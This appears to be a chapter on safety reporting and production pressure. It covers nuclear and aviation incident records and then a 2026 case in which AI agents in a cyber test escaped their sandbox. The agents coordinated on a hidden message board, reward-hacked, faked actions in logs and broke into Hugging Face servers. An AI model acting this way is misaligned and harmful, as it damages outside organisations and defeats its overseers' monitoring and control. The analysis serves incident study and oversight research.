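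The researchers ask whether Atlanta's figures mean that a collision is more likely there or that its staff are better at keeping aircraft close together safely. This is the same distinction as the one between vulnerable and resilient near-misses. Investigators cannot tell which explanation is right from the counts alone, but they could review each of the 21 cases to check whether the pilots and controllers had seen the conflict and were already dealing with it.

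### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied both near-miss history and pressure from a deadline or a superior. The project manager in the story was short of time in every version, so the ratings cannot show whether time pressure mattered. In their 2011 article, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen advise managers to watch especially closely for near-misses when schedules or budgets are tight. The advice is sensible, but it assumes an effect that their experiments did not test.

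Other experiments have varied time pressure without giving participants any history of near-misses. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* describes earlier experiments by Kocher and colleagues, in which people who had to choose quickly took fewer risks with losses and about the same risks with gains. Its four new experiments, with about 1,700 people, gave different results. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* also describes the earlier findings as mixed. Having a few seconds to choose a gamble is not much like being under pressure from a manager to launch by a certain date.

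The missing experiment would put people in charge of something like the rover and assign them at random to four groups. Half would hear about earlier near-misses that did no harm. Within each half, some would have a supervisor who insisted on a deadline, and the others would be free to wait. The results might look like this, with invented percentages for how many people take the risk:

| | No earlier near-misses | Earlier harmless near-misses |
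|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 20% | 40% |
| Supervisor insists on a deadline | 40% | 80% |

The two rows would be the same if only near-miss history mattered, and the two columns would be the same if only pressure mattered. In this example, near-misses raise risk-taking by 20 percentage points without a deadline and by 40 with one. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group, or 640 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between those two effects at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Removing either the complacency or the deadline would cut risk-taking from 80 to 40 per cent, so it would make little sense to ask which was the main cause.

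The researchers should also ask participants to describe the earlier near-misses in their own words. If participants with a demanding supervisor more often described the near-misses as proof that the rover was sturdy, then pressure would be causing the complacency, which is a separate cause in the organisational-practice explanation.

A simulation could also test reporting. The computer would log every near-miss during the task, and participants would decide which ones to report to the supervisor. Researchers could then compare the log with the reports to see whether the deadline caused more near-misses, fewer reports or both.

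An experiment with students might underestimate the effect of pressure, because a pretend supervisor cannot end anyone's career. Airline pilots and nuclear operators already train in realistic simulators, often with their usual colleagues. Researchers could run the experiment in those simulators, with a real manager setting the deadline.

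## How reporting systems shape the record

In a simulator, a computer can log every near-miss, so researchers can see which ones people did not report. Real workplaces rarely have such a log, so researchers usually have only the reports and don't know how many events occurred or what share of them staff reported. A rise in reports could therefore mean worse safety or more willingness to report. If a plant's reports rise from 100 to 120 a year, it may have had 20 per cent more events, or it may have had 200 events in both years, with staff reporting half of them in the first year and 60 per cent in the second.

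Researchers can estimate how much reporting has changed if some events, such as emergency shutdowns, are impossible to hide. Suppose the plant had 10 emergency shutdowns in the first year and 8 in the second, and every other kind of event became rarer in the same proportion. Events would then have fallen by 20 per cent while reports rose by 20 per cent, so the probability of an event being reported must have risen by half (1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5).

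### French reactors and their local commissions

Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2022), in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, used this reasoning to ask whether local monitoring makes reactors safer or leads their managers to report more. The company EDF runs all of France's power reactors, but each plant's managers decide what to report. They must tell the nuclear safety authority, ASN, about any "significant" safety event, normally within two working days. Most of these events are small departures from the operating rules.

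A 2017 working version, *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, describes the method in detail. Since 2006 every French *département* with a nuclear plant has had to fund a commission to monitor the plant. At least half the members are elected politicians, and the rest come from environmental groups, trade unions and the informed public. The commissions meet the plant's managers two or three times a year, receive a list of recent events and pass on what they learn to local people, but they cannot punish anyone. Their budgets range from about €4,000 to €198,000 a year, and the richer commissions can hire independent experts, for example to test rivers for radioactivity.

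Bizet and colleagues model a manager who weighs what they lose by reporting an event against the penalty if inspectors find that it was left out. Suppose the manager loses 2 points for each report, and the penalty for each discovered omission, multiplied by the chance of an inspection, is 10 points. If an inspection is equally likely to reveal any share of the events, from none to all, the manager does best to report 1 − 2/10, or 80 per cent. If a commission's scrutiny doubles the expected penalty to 20 points, the best share rises to 90 per cent. If the expected penalty stays at 10 points but head office cuts bonuses for each reported event, so that the manager loses 5 points per report, the best share falls to 50 per cent. The bonus cuts would also give the manager a reason to prevent events, which would reduce the number of reports further.

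The researchers looked for budget changes unrelated to the plant, because comparing well-funded commissions with poorly funded ones could mislead. A commission that distrusts its plant may ask for more money, so high budgets could go with few reports because the managers were already hiding events. A *département* that takes in more revenue than it forecast tends to give its commission more money about two years later, after publishing its accounts. The researchers used these forecasting errors to estimate the effect of a larger budget on reports from 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015.

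To separate safety from reporting, they chose two kinds of event that managers can hardly hide. Automatic shutdowns show up in a reactor's output, as in Hausman's study, and inspectors can easily detect an unplanned use of the emergency safeguard systems. They also measured how much electricity the reactors lost to overrunning maintenance and sudden stops, assuming that more careful managers would lose less.

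| Measure | Yearly average per reactor | Estimated effect of an extra €1,000 for the commission |
|---|---|---|
| All reported events | 12.9 | +0.13 |
| Automatic shutdowns | 0.81 | No clear effect |
| Unplanned uses of safeguard systems | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Electricity lost to overrunning maintenance | 4.8% | No clear effect |
| Electricity lost to sudden stops | 3.3% | No clear effect |

An extra €1,000 raised reports by about 1 per cent, with no clear change in shutdowns or lost electricity. Bizet and colleagues conclude that monitoring made managers comply better with the reporting rules. The 2020 version of the article, which uses records going back to 1978, also found "little or no direct effect on safety".

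By one estimate, if France had divided the same total budget equally among the commissions in 2014, the average number of reports per reactor would have been 13.6 instead of 11.9. Anyone who judged safety by the number of reports would have thought the reactors 14 per cent more dangerous, although the only change was in how local governments divided modest grants.

### How firm is the French result?

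The 1 per cent figure comes from comparing each reactor with itself over time, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 2 per cent. Comparisons that control less fully for differences between reactors give a smaller but more precise estimate of about half a per cent. The result disappeared in some versions of the analysis that used the logarithm of the budget. The evidence that monitoring raised reporting is therefore only suggestive.

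In *Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"* (2017), the economist Sylvain Chabé-Ferret worried that commissions have larger budgets where there are many big, old facilities, which might report more events whatever the commission did. He was discussing an earlier version of the analysis, which used the number of Green candidates where the later one uses forecasting errors. The later analysis compares each reactor with itself, which removes the effect of its size, and also allows for its age, so his objection has less force against it.

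The finding on safeguard systems is harder to interpret. The researchers call the effect small, but a fall of 0.03 from an average of 0.21 is about 13 per cent for each €1,000. At that rate, about €7,500 would eliminate these events, which is hard to believe. Such events are rare, so the estimate may mostly reflect chance. If the fall is real, the commissions improved safety a little as well as reporting.

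Managers may also have reported more because they looked harder for problems, not because they stopped hiding them. Bizet and colleagues cannot distinguish between these two explanations, so they suggest describing the effect as greater transparency.

Testing the pressure account depends most on the assumption that other events rise and fall with shutdowns. That may be reasonable for a local commission, which has no interest in how much electricity the plant sells, but it would be much less reasonable after a budget cut. An owner who wants more output has a reason to prevent shutdowns while neglecting hazards that do not interrupt production, as the comparison of American reactors with Chinese firms suggested. Shutdowns would then fall while reports of other hazards rose, and a researcher using the French method could mistake worsening safety for better reporting.

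EDF says in its *Universal Registration Document 2022* that automatic shutdowns across its French nuclear fleet have fallen by a factor of four in twenty years, to 15 in 2022. But Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reports that events at level 1 of the international severity scale have increased by more than 30 per cent since 2017. Part of this increase may come from better reporting, because ASN, the French nuclear regulator, had found that EDF did not always follow the rules on handling and notifying deviations, and EDF tightened its procedures in 2019. Part of the fall in shutdowns may come from reactors running less, since many were out of service for much of 2022 because of corrosion.

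In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found that American nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and staff who were less well trained for emergencies. If being close to the regulator only made plants report more, the nearer plants would have had more recorded incidents. They had fewer, which suggests that oversight improved safety, though other differences between the plants could also contribute.

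### How the US Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The French rules compel managers to report. The best-known American system instead offers people confidentiality and some protection from punishment. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 six weeks later, which killed all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that only United's own staff had heard about the earlier incident. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains, people in aviation had misgivings about sending sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 and works as follows:

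1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation sends NASA a form, online or by post. The top part, called the ID strip, contains the sender's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another body that can act, without identifying the sender.
3. Analysts group reports of the same event together and choose some for full analysis. They may telephone the sender with questions.
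4. NASA stamps the ID strip and returns it to the sender as proof of filing. It keeps no copy and removes other identifying details from the report.
5. Analysts code the events and their causes, check the coding and add the record to a public database. NASA then destroys the original.

The analysts include retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time, to avoid conflicts of interest.

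The FAA promises not to seek the identity of anyone in a report or use the report to punish them. It may still learn of a violation in another way, such as from a controller. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may then record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified. The person must have had no violation on record in the previous five years, and must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

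NASA forwards reports of accidents or crimes, with names attached, to the authorities concerned instead of processing them. Researchers therefore cannot use ASRS to compare the causes of near-misses with those of accidents.

The first condition matters more for the pressure account. AOPA, an American pilots' association, discusses it in *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*. Suppose an airline pushes a captain to leave on time, and the captain knowingly skips a required check. If the captain reports this, NASA will still keep the captain's name from the FAA, but the report will not prevent a penalty if the FAA finds out another way. A captain who forgot the check would be protected from the penalty. The system therefore gives people the least reason to report violations they committed knowingly, which are the near-misses that the simplest version of the pressure account predicts.

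### Why ASRS counts are not rates

NASA received about 400 reports a month when ASRS began and 8,841 a month in 2023. Reports increased 22-fold because more people were flying, more of them knew about the programme, and sending a report had become easier, not because of a matching increase in danger. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, probably mostly because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and were back to 106,087 by 2023.

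Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would correct for exposure but not for how likely pilots are to report a mistake. Pilots have much more to gain from filing within ten days if they suspect that a controller noticed their mistake than if they are sure nobody did. ASRS may therefore receive more reports about an airport after it installs radar that makes mistakes easier to detect, even if pilots there make no more mistakes than before.

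The public database gives an even less direct picture. FAA's *Business Rules* says that NASA enters less than 20 per cent of the reports it receives, and staff told the Flight Safety Foundation that flat funding limited how many they could select. If NASA can afford to analyse 20,000 reports a year, the database will grow by about 20,000 whether people send 100,000 or 200,000. Analysts also choose reports for what others can learn from them, so the share of the database that concerns fatigue, for example, may not match the share of near-misses that involve it.

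Removing the airline's name from reports, as NASA does, persuades pilots to describe pressure from their employers. But without the name, outside researchers cannot match those descriptions to the airline's accounts or check whether near-misses became more common after it cut its maintenance budget.

ASRS's designers did not intend it to measure rates, so these limitations do not make it a failure. A single report can reveal a confusing chart or a faulty navigation aid. In one recent case, a report led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction, and the report would have been just as useful if nobody else had reported the error.

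### Mandatory reports and automatic records

| | Voluntary reports (ASRS) | Mandatory reports (French reactors) | Automatic records (flight data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what selects the events | Anyone who saw them | Plant managers | Software with preset limits |
| Main gaps | Knowing violations, and mistakes that nobody noticed | Events that managers missed or hid | Events within the limits, and aircraft without the equipment |
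| Evidence of motives | The reporter's own account | The plant's written analysis | None |

Mandatory reporting, which some newer laws also impose on AI developers, gives people a reason to report events that embarrass them. Its effect depends on inspections, since the expected penalty in the French model is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of an inspection. A captured regulator could keep the duty to report but make it meaningless by rarely inspecting.

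The date of a mandatory report can also mislead. In 2020 EDF reported several defects that had been present in emergency diesel generators since installation. If EDF found them by inspecting more carefully, a researcher who dated the defects by their reports would wrongly conclude that safety had suddenly worsened.

In *flight data monitoring*, an airline collects data from its aircraft after ordinary flights, and software searches it for values outside preset limits, such as too high a speed on approach. Nobody has to decide whether to report an event. The count still depends on human choices, because an airline that lowers the speed limit in its software will find more fast approaches in the same flights. Automatic systems can also have blind spots. The collision-warning system near Reagan National, for example, stopped issuing commands at low altitude.

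Using both kinds of record is more informative than using either alone. Suppose an airline's software finds 200 fast approaches in one year, of which pilots report 30, or 15 per cent. The next year the airline shortens the time between flights, the software finds 300, and pilots again report 30, or 10 per cent. From the reports alone, the airline would see no change. Comparing them with the software's data would show that fast approaches had risen by half and that pilots were reporting a smaller share of them. If the total number of approaches and the software's limits stayed the same, this would be good evidence that the tighter schedule affected both safety and reporting.

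Such a comparison probably overestimates how candid pilots are about other mistakes, because they know the aircraft has already recorded a fast approach. How an airline handles the recordings may also affect what pilots report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that nobody has explicitly settled how ASRS immunity applies to events that flight data monitoring detects, and that this uncertainty might affect what crews report.

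### Estimating how much goes unreported

Medical records could reveal unreported injuries in the same way. Suppose the firms on a large building site log 3 injuries a year per 100 workers, but claims on the site's medical insurance reveal another 9 that the firms should have logged. The logs would then contain 3 of the 12 injuries, or 25 per cent.

The share of injuries that firms log may also differ between them. Suppose firms with a poor safety climate log 20 per cent of their injuries and firms with a good one log 50 per cent. If a firm of each kind logs the same number, the one with the poor climate has had 2.5 times as many injuries (50 ÷ 20). A regulator who ranked firms by their logs could easily praise those that had more injuries.

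Researchers could study the effect of production pressure by asking workers how much pressure they feel, how many accidents they have had and how many they reported. But unhappy workers might give gloomier answers to every question, which would make pressure and accidents appear linked even if they weren't. Measuring pressure from the firm's production targets instead would make the survey more convincing.

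Medical claims are of little use for counting near-misses, which seldom injure anyone. Dillon and her colleagues found that NASA staff reported near-misses at a higher rate when the safety climate was stronger, but without an independent count of near-misses they could not calculate what share staff had reported.

### When pressure lowers the reporting probability

If pressure discourages reporting, an incident log will tend to understate the effect of pressure. The space agency in the earlier worked example had a quarter of its exposure in the weeks before launch dates. Suppose near-misses are three times as frequent per hour in those weeks, but staff are so busy that they are only a third as likely to report each one. The two effects cancel, and the deadline weeks contain 25 per cent of the logged near-misses. The practice and structural accounts predict the same share, so a researcher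 who trusted the log would conclude that the deadlines had done no harm.

Pressure can reduce reporting even when no one orders a cover-up, because people who have knowingly broken a rule to meet a target have the most to lose by reporting it. Weak oversight also keeps evidence out of the record. For example, inspectors seem to have avoided politically connected Chinese firms and so found fewer violations at those firms.

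A plant may have few incident reports because it is safe or because its workers are afraid to report, so an empty log is not in itself evidence of pressure. An independent record, such as medical claims or flight data, can show which reason applies. Without one, the log should hardly change a researcher's view. Treating both many reports and few as signs of pressure makes the pressure explanation impossible to refute.

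Pressure to improve safety can make the safety record look worse. After an accident elsewhere, a regulator may demand that plants look harder for problems, and the number of reports will then rise. Someone who compared reports before and after could wrongly conclude that the regulator's intervention had made the plants less safe.

### How cause categories affect the findings

Even a log of every near-miss can omit pressure if the reporting form has no field for it. Suppose a crew skipped a check in 100 near-misses, 60 of them because of an owner's deadline. If the form allows only one cause, and investigators choose the action closest to the event, the log will show 100 skipped checks and no cases of pressure. If the form also has a field for why the crew skipped the check, the log could show all 60 cases of pressure.

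In their 2009 article *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight accident investigation manuals and described how the model of accidents behind a manual influences which causes investigators look for. The Australian bureau's old standard of proof similarly kept most organisational factors out of its reports.

NASA says ASRS is particularly concerned with human performance, and it lists time pressure among its human-factors research topics, alongside memory and confusion. This suits a system meant to help crews, but readers may come to see time pressure as something the pilot failed to cope with, even when the airline's timetable created it. NASA also sorts its safety alerts by subject, such as airport maintenance, aircraft systems and air traffic control procedures. It issued 1,556 alerts from 2014 to 2023, and the largest group (389) concerned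 airport facilities. None of the named subjects refers to schedules or budgets. However, alerts go to organisations that can fix a specific hazard, so these totals are a poor measure of how often commercial pressure contributed.

French reactor reports have the same problem. In 2020 ASN noted an increase in significant events attributed to insufficient or incorrect documentation by the operating team. Events would fall into this category whether the team had grown careless or EDF had given it too little time to prepare the documents, so a researcher would need staffing and workload records to tell whether bad practice explains the increase.

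## Incidents at AI developers and the rules for reporting them

AI developers can keep much fuller automatic records than the operators of reactors or airliners, because their software can log almost every step a model takes, including its written reasoning. But the logs contain little about why staff set up a test as they did or let it continue, so an investigator who has only the logs will struggle to tell bad practice from outside pressure. The best-documented example is a break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

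### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they carried out a task in many steps and could run commands and use other software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the agents.

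OpenAI published a technical report on the failure in August 2026. On 8 July, agents got out of the isolated environment and reached the internet. They found login details there belonging to users of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code.

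OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

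The break-in injured nobody, so it was an accident if the stolen code and data count as a serious loss, and a near-miss if they don't. Either way, it was a near-miss for something worse, since a similar breach could hit a bank or a hospital, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The two investigations disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

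Both investigations link the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

### Who knew what

OpenAI's report gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
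|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this, and saw an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed under heavy use by agents | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and made repairs |
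| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests | Leaders of incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19–20 July | Another alert | Staff traced the break-in to OpenAI's own agents |

The sequence of events supports the practice account well. Staff had three warnings before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on them. The company says some of them could have led to an earlier response. It had monitored its models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less during research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the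 breach. The company is judging its own repairs with hindsight, but the gap in monitoring it describes is specific and plausible.

One group saw the message board in May and another traced it in June, but the people running incident response did not understand what it meant. This looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy than her normalization of deviance, because the knowledge seems to have stayed with the teams that happened to find the problem.

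OpenAI's reforms also suggest that nobody had settled who could stop a test. The company says it will specify which teams must respond to an incident and who may pause the work. In June, the test continued after a real alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause if they receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false.

Training had made the problem worse. Some training tasks depended on tools or files that were missing or broken, and agents looked for unintended ways to finish them. When these worked, the training software rewarded the agents, which made the behaviour more likely. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A larger or slower checking process might have caught more of the faulty tasks, so this explanation is consistent with both bad practice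 and haste.

The structural account also has some support. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", a combination of unsolvable tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. This resembles Perrow's description of accidents caused by unexpected interactions. The attack was also fast, going from one compromised server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. However, agents had used the same internal service to reach the internet in May, so only the details of the failure were new. Staff did not learn of the attack until a week after it ended, so its speed was not what prevented them from stepping in.

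### What the investigators could not ask

According to OpenAI's report, the company restarted tests on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The report does not explain why the tests restarted so soon, and it does not discuss competitors or release dates. Managers may have believed that the repairs had worked, or they may have wanted the results quickly.

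About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, which is evidence against a launch deadline as the cause. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. A race to improve later models could still have affected how carefully staff ran the tests, but a deadline for releasing the research model could not.

The outside researchers could not investigate pressure. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and what the agents did (METR, 2026). The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May. The researchers accepted no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions,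 except where they note it.

Both reports would probably have left out commercial pressure even if there had been a great deal of it, so the omission is almost no evidence that there was none. By contrast, the Rogers Commission could question the people who had approved *Challenger*'s launch.

The investigation also showed that AI agents can fake actions in the automatic records of their work, a problem that does not arise with flight recorders. METR and Redwood found faked actions in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They acknowledge that its analysis contained errors and that they might not have noticed if it had been deliberately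 misleading.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, has made the most direct public claim of commercial pressure. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as blaming an internal culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which combines the pressure and practice explanations.

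It is also an allegation by one side in a lawsuit. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If so, the incident may owe less to OpenAI's own habits. But the laboratories share a competitive market and similar technology, so the reply does not help decide between pressure and the structural account.

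*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how serious the incidents were or whether they clustered before releases. They also cannot calculate a rate, because the number of test runs is not public.

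Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring and secure test environments. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which would not worry a large company that weighed costs as an amoral calculator does. But a court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices.

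The lawsuit could eventually produce better evidence than either technical report. Other states are also investigating. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 attorneys general told the company in August to preserve its records. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served a subpoena. Emails about the decision to continue the test in June, or to restart it in July, would be much more informative about pressure than more logs.

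### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said one of its models had hacked real systems in testing. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies.

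A misconfigured test is a failure of practice, but pressure could still have caused it if an engineer had one day to do a week's work.

The timing of the disclosures is also a misleading guide to when the break-ins happened. Several companies reported break-ins within weeks of one another in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic's had begun in April. After OpenAI disclosed its own case, other companies probably searched their logs harder or felt more obliged to publish what they found.

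### Competition, government and the pauses of 2026

The clearest public evidence that competition affects safety policy comes from before the break-ins. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company thus wrote into its own rules that a competitor's progress could outweigh a safety measure, which is very close to the definition of commercial pressure.

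Anthropic's misconfigured tests began about two months after the policy change, so the change could have contributed to them, but no public evidence connects the two. The break-ins resulted from how staff set up particular tests. The old pledge concerned whether to go on developing powerful models, so a company could keep such a pledge and still misconfigure a test.

Political pressure is harder to connect with these events. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so his vow cannot have contributed to the attack (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). It could weaken oversight from now on, and researchers could compare incidents before and after it.

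The strongest evidence against explaining these incidents by pressure alone is that the companies halted some of their work. OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused again after further incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

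A defender of the pressure account can reply that most of these pauses followed a public embarrassment. American coal mines also gave up output for safety after a disaster elsewhere in their state. At least 15 attorneys general were watching OpenAI by August, so caution had become commercially sensible. The pauses are good evidence that pressure for output does not always override safety concerns, but weaker evidence about how much that pressure mattered in June, when staff let the test continue.

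The decision to shelve the release is harder to explain away because internal tests prompted it rather than another break-in, but it was made under the same legal threat. To separate the effect of the tests from that of the threat, a researcher would need to know how often laboratories delayed models for safety reasons before July 2026, and companies do not routinely disclose such delays.

Researchers therefore cannot tell from the public record whether the missed warnings at OpenAI came from poor practice alone. The record does not include the company's testing schedule, the workload of the on-call staff or the reasons for the restart. Ideally, researchers would also compare the leading laboratories with one that ran similar tests on similar models and had no competitors, but no such laboratory seems to exist.

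### Does normalization of deviance describe AI laboratories?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories may drift towards disaster even when their staff follow every safety procedure. They find four mechanisms in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases:

- production pressure, which makes people who urge caution prove that there is a danger;
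- false assurance, in which people take past success as proof of safety;
- structural secrecy;
- the erosion of independent oversight.

They then argue that all four operate in AI development. Laboratories compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. Each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Safety researchers may not reach the people who decide on releases, and several have resigned in public, saying their employers put products ahead of safety. The companies also write and apply their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees certified parts of the company's aircraft.

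The analogy is useful for deciding where to look, but it is weak evidence that laboratories are drifting. All three cases ended in disaster. According to the article, they were chosen for their thorough records and do not show how often such conditions lead to failure. Nobody knows what percentage of comparable organisations without a disaster had all four mechanisms. If it were 80 per cent, and every organisation that later had a disaster also had all four, finding them in an AI laboratory would raise the odds of disaster by only 25 per cent (a likelihood ratio of 1.25).

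The article also gives no basis for choosing between practice and pressure, because it treats both as parts of one process. That process is flexible enough to cover Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, which Barkett and colleagues attribute partly to informal workarounds that had become standard practice. They call their reading complementary to his.

Normalization of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues say that AI is so new that industry practice has become the baseline. If so, some laboratories may be setting poor standards from the start, which would call for a different remedy from restoring good ones. OpenAI did have a clear standard in the Hugging Face case, since it meant the agents to stay off the open internet. Its staff let a test continue after a warning. NASA's engineers treated earlier breaches as precedents, but the public timeline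 of the OpenAI case covers only about two months and does not show its staff doing the same.

The article acknowledges most of these limits. It says it "cannot offer a smoking gun" and that the resignations and policy changes could also come from organisations that are learning. It notes that AI laboratories discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but says this awareness is probably not enough.

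Its best contribution is to propose a test in which researchers record when laboratories' published safety policies became stricter or looser. Changes should follow new information about safety if laboratories are learning, but if they are normalizing deviance, Barkett and colleagues expect the policies to loosen when competitive events occur, such as a rival's release. Anthropic's change of February 2026, which referred to competitors, would be evidence of the second pattern.

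However, a policy that loosens when a rival advances is better evidence of commercial pressure than of normalization, which can happen without any rival. The test would be more useful if it predicted separately that commercial pressure loosens policies after competitors' releases and that normalization loosens them after long periods without incidents.

Researchers would also have to allow for coincidence. If rivals released models at random, once every three weeks on average, about 76 per cent of policy changes would come within 30 days after a release even if competition had no effect. Researchers should therefore check whether looser policies follow releases more often than stricter ones do.

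### What the laws require developers to report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in three laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover developers of the most powerful models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some that employers use in hiring.

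| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same, as California defines it | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Near-misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California | No |
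| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Depends on the delayed rules for high-risk systems |

The New York deadline comes from the governor's announcement when she signed the law in December 2025. The European date is less clear, because the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before those dates. Article 55 of the Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

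SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The theft of a model and the loss of control over one count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind can include a near-miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

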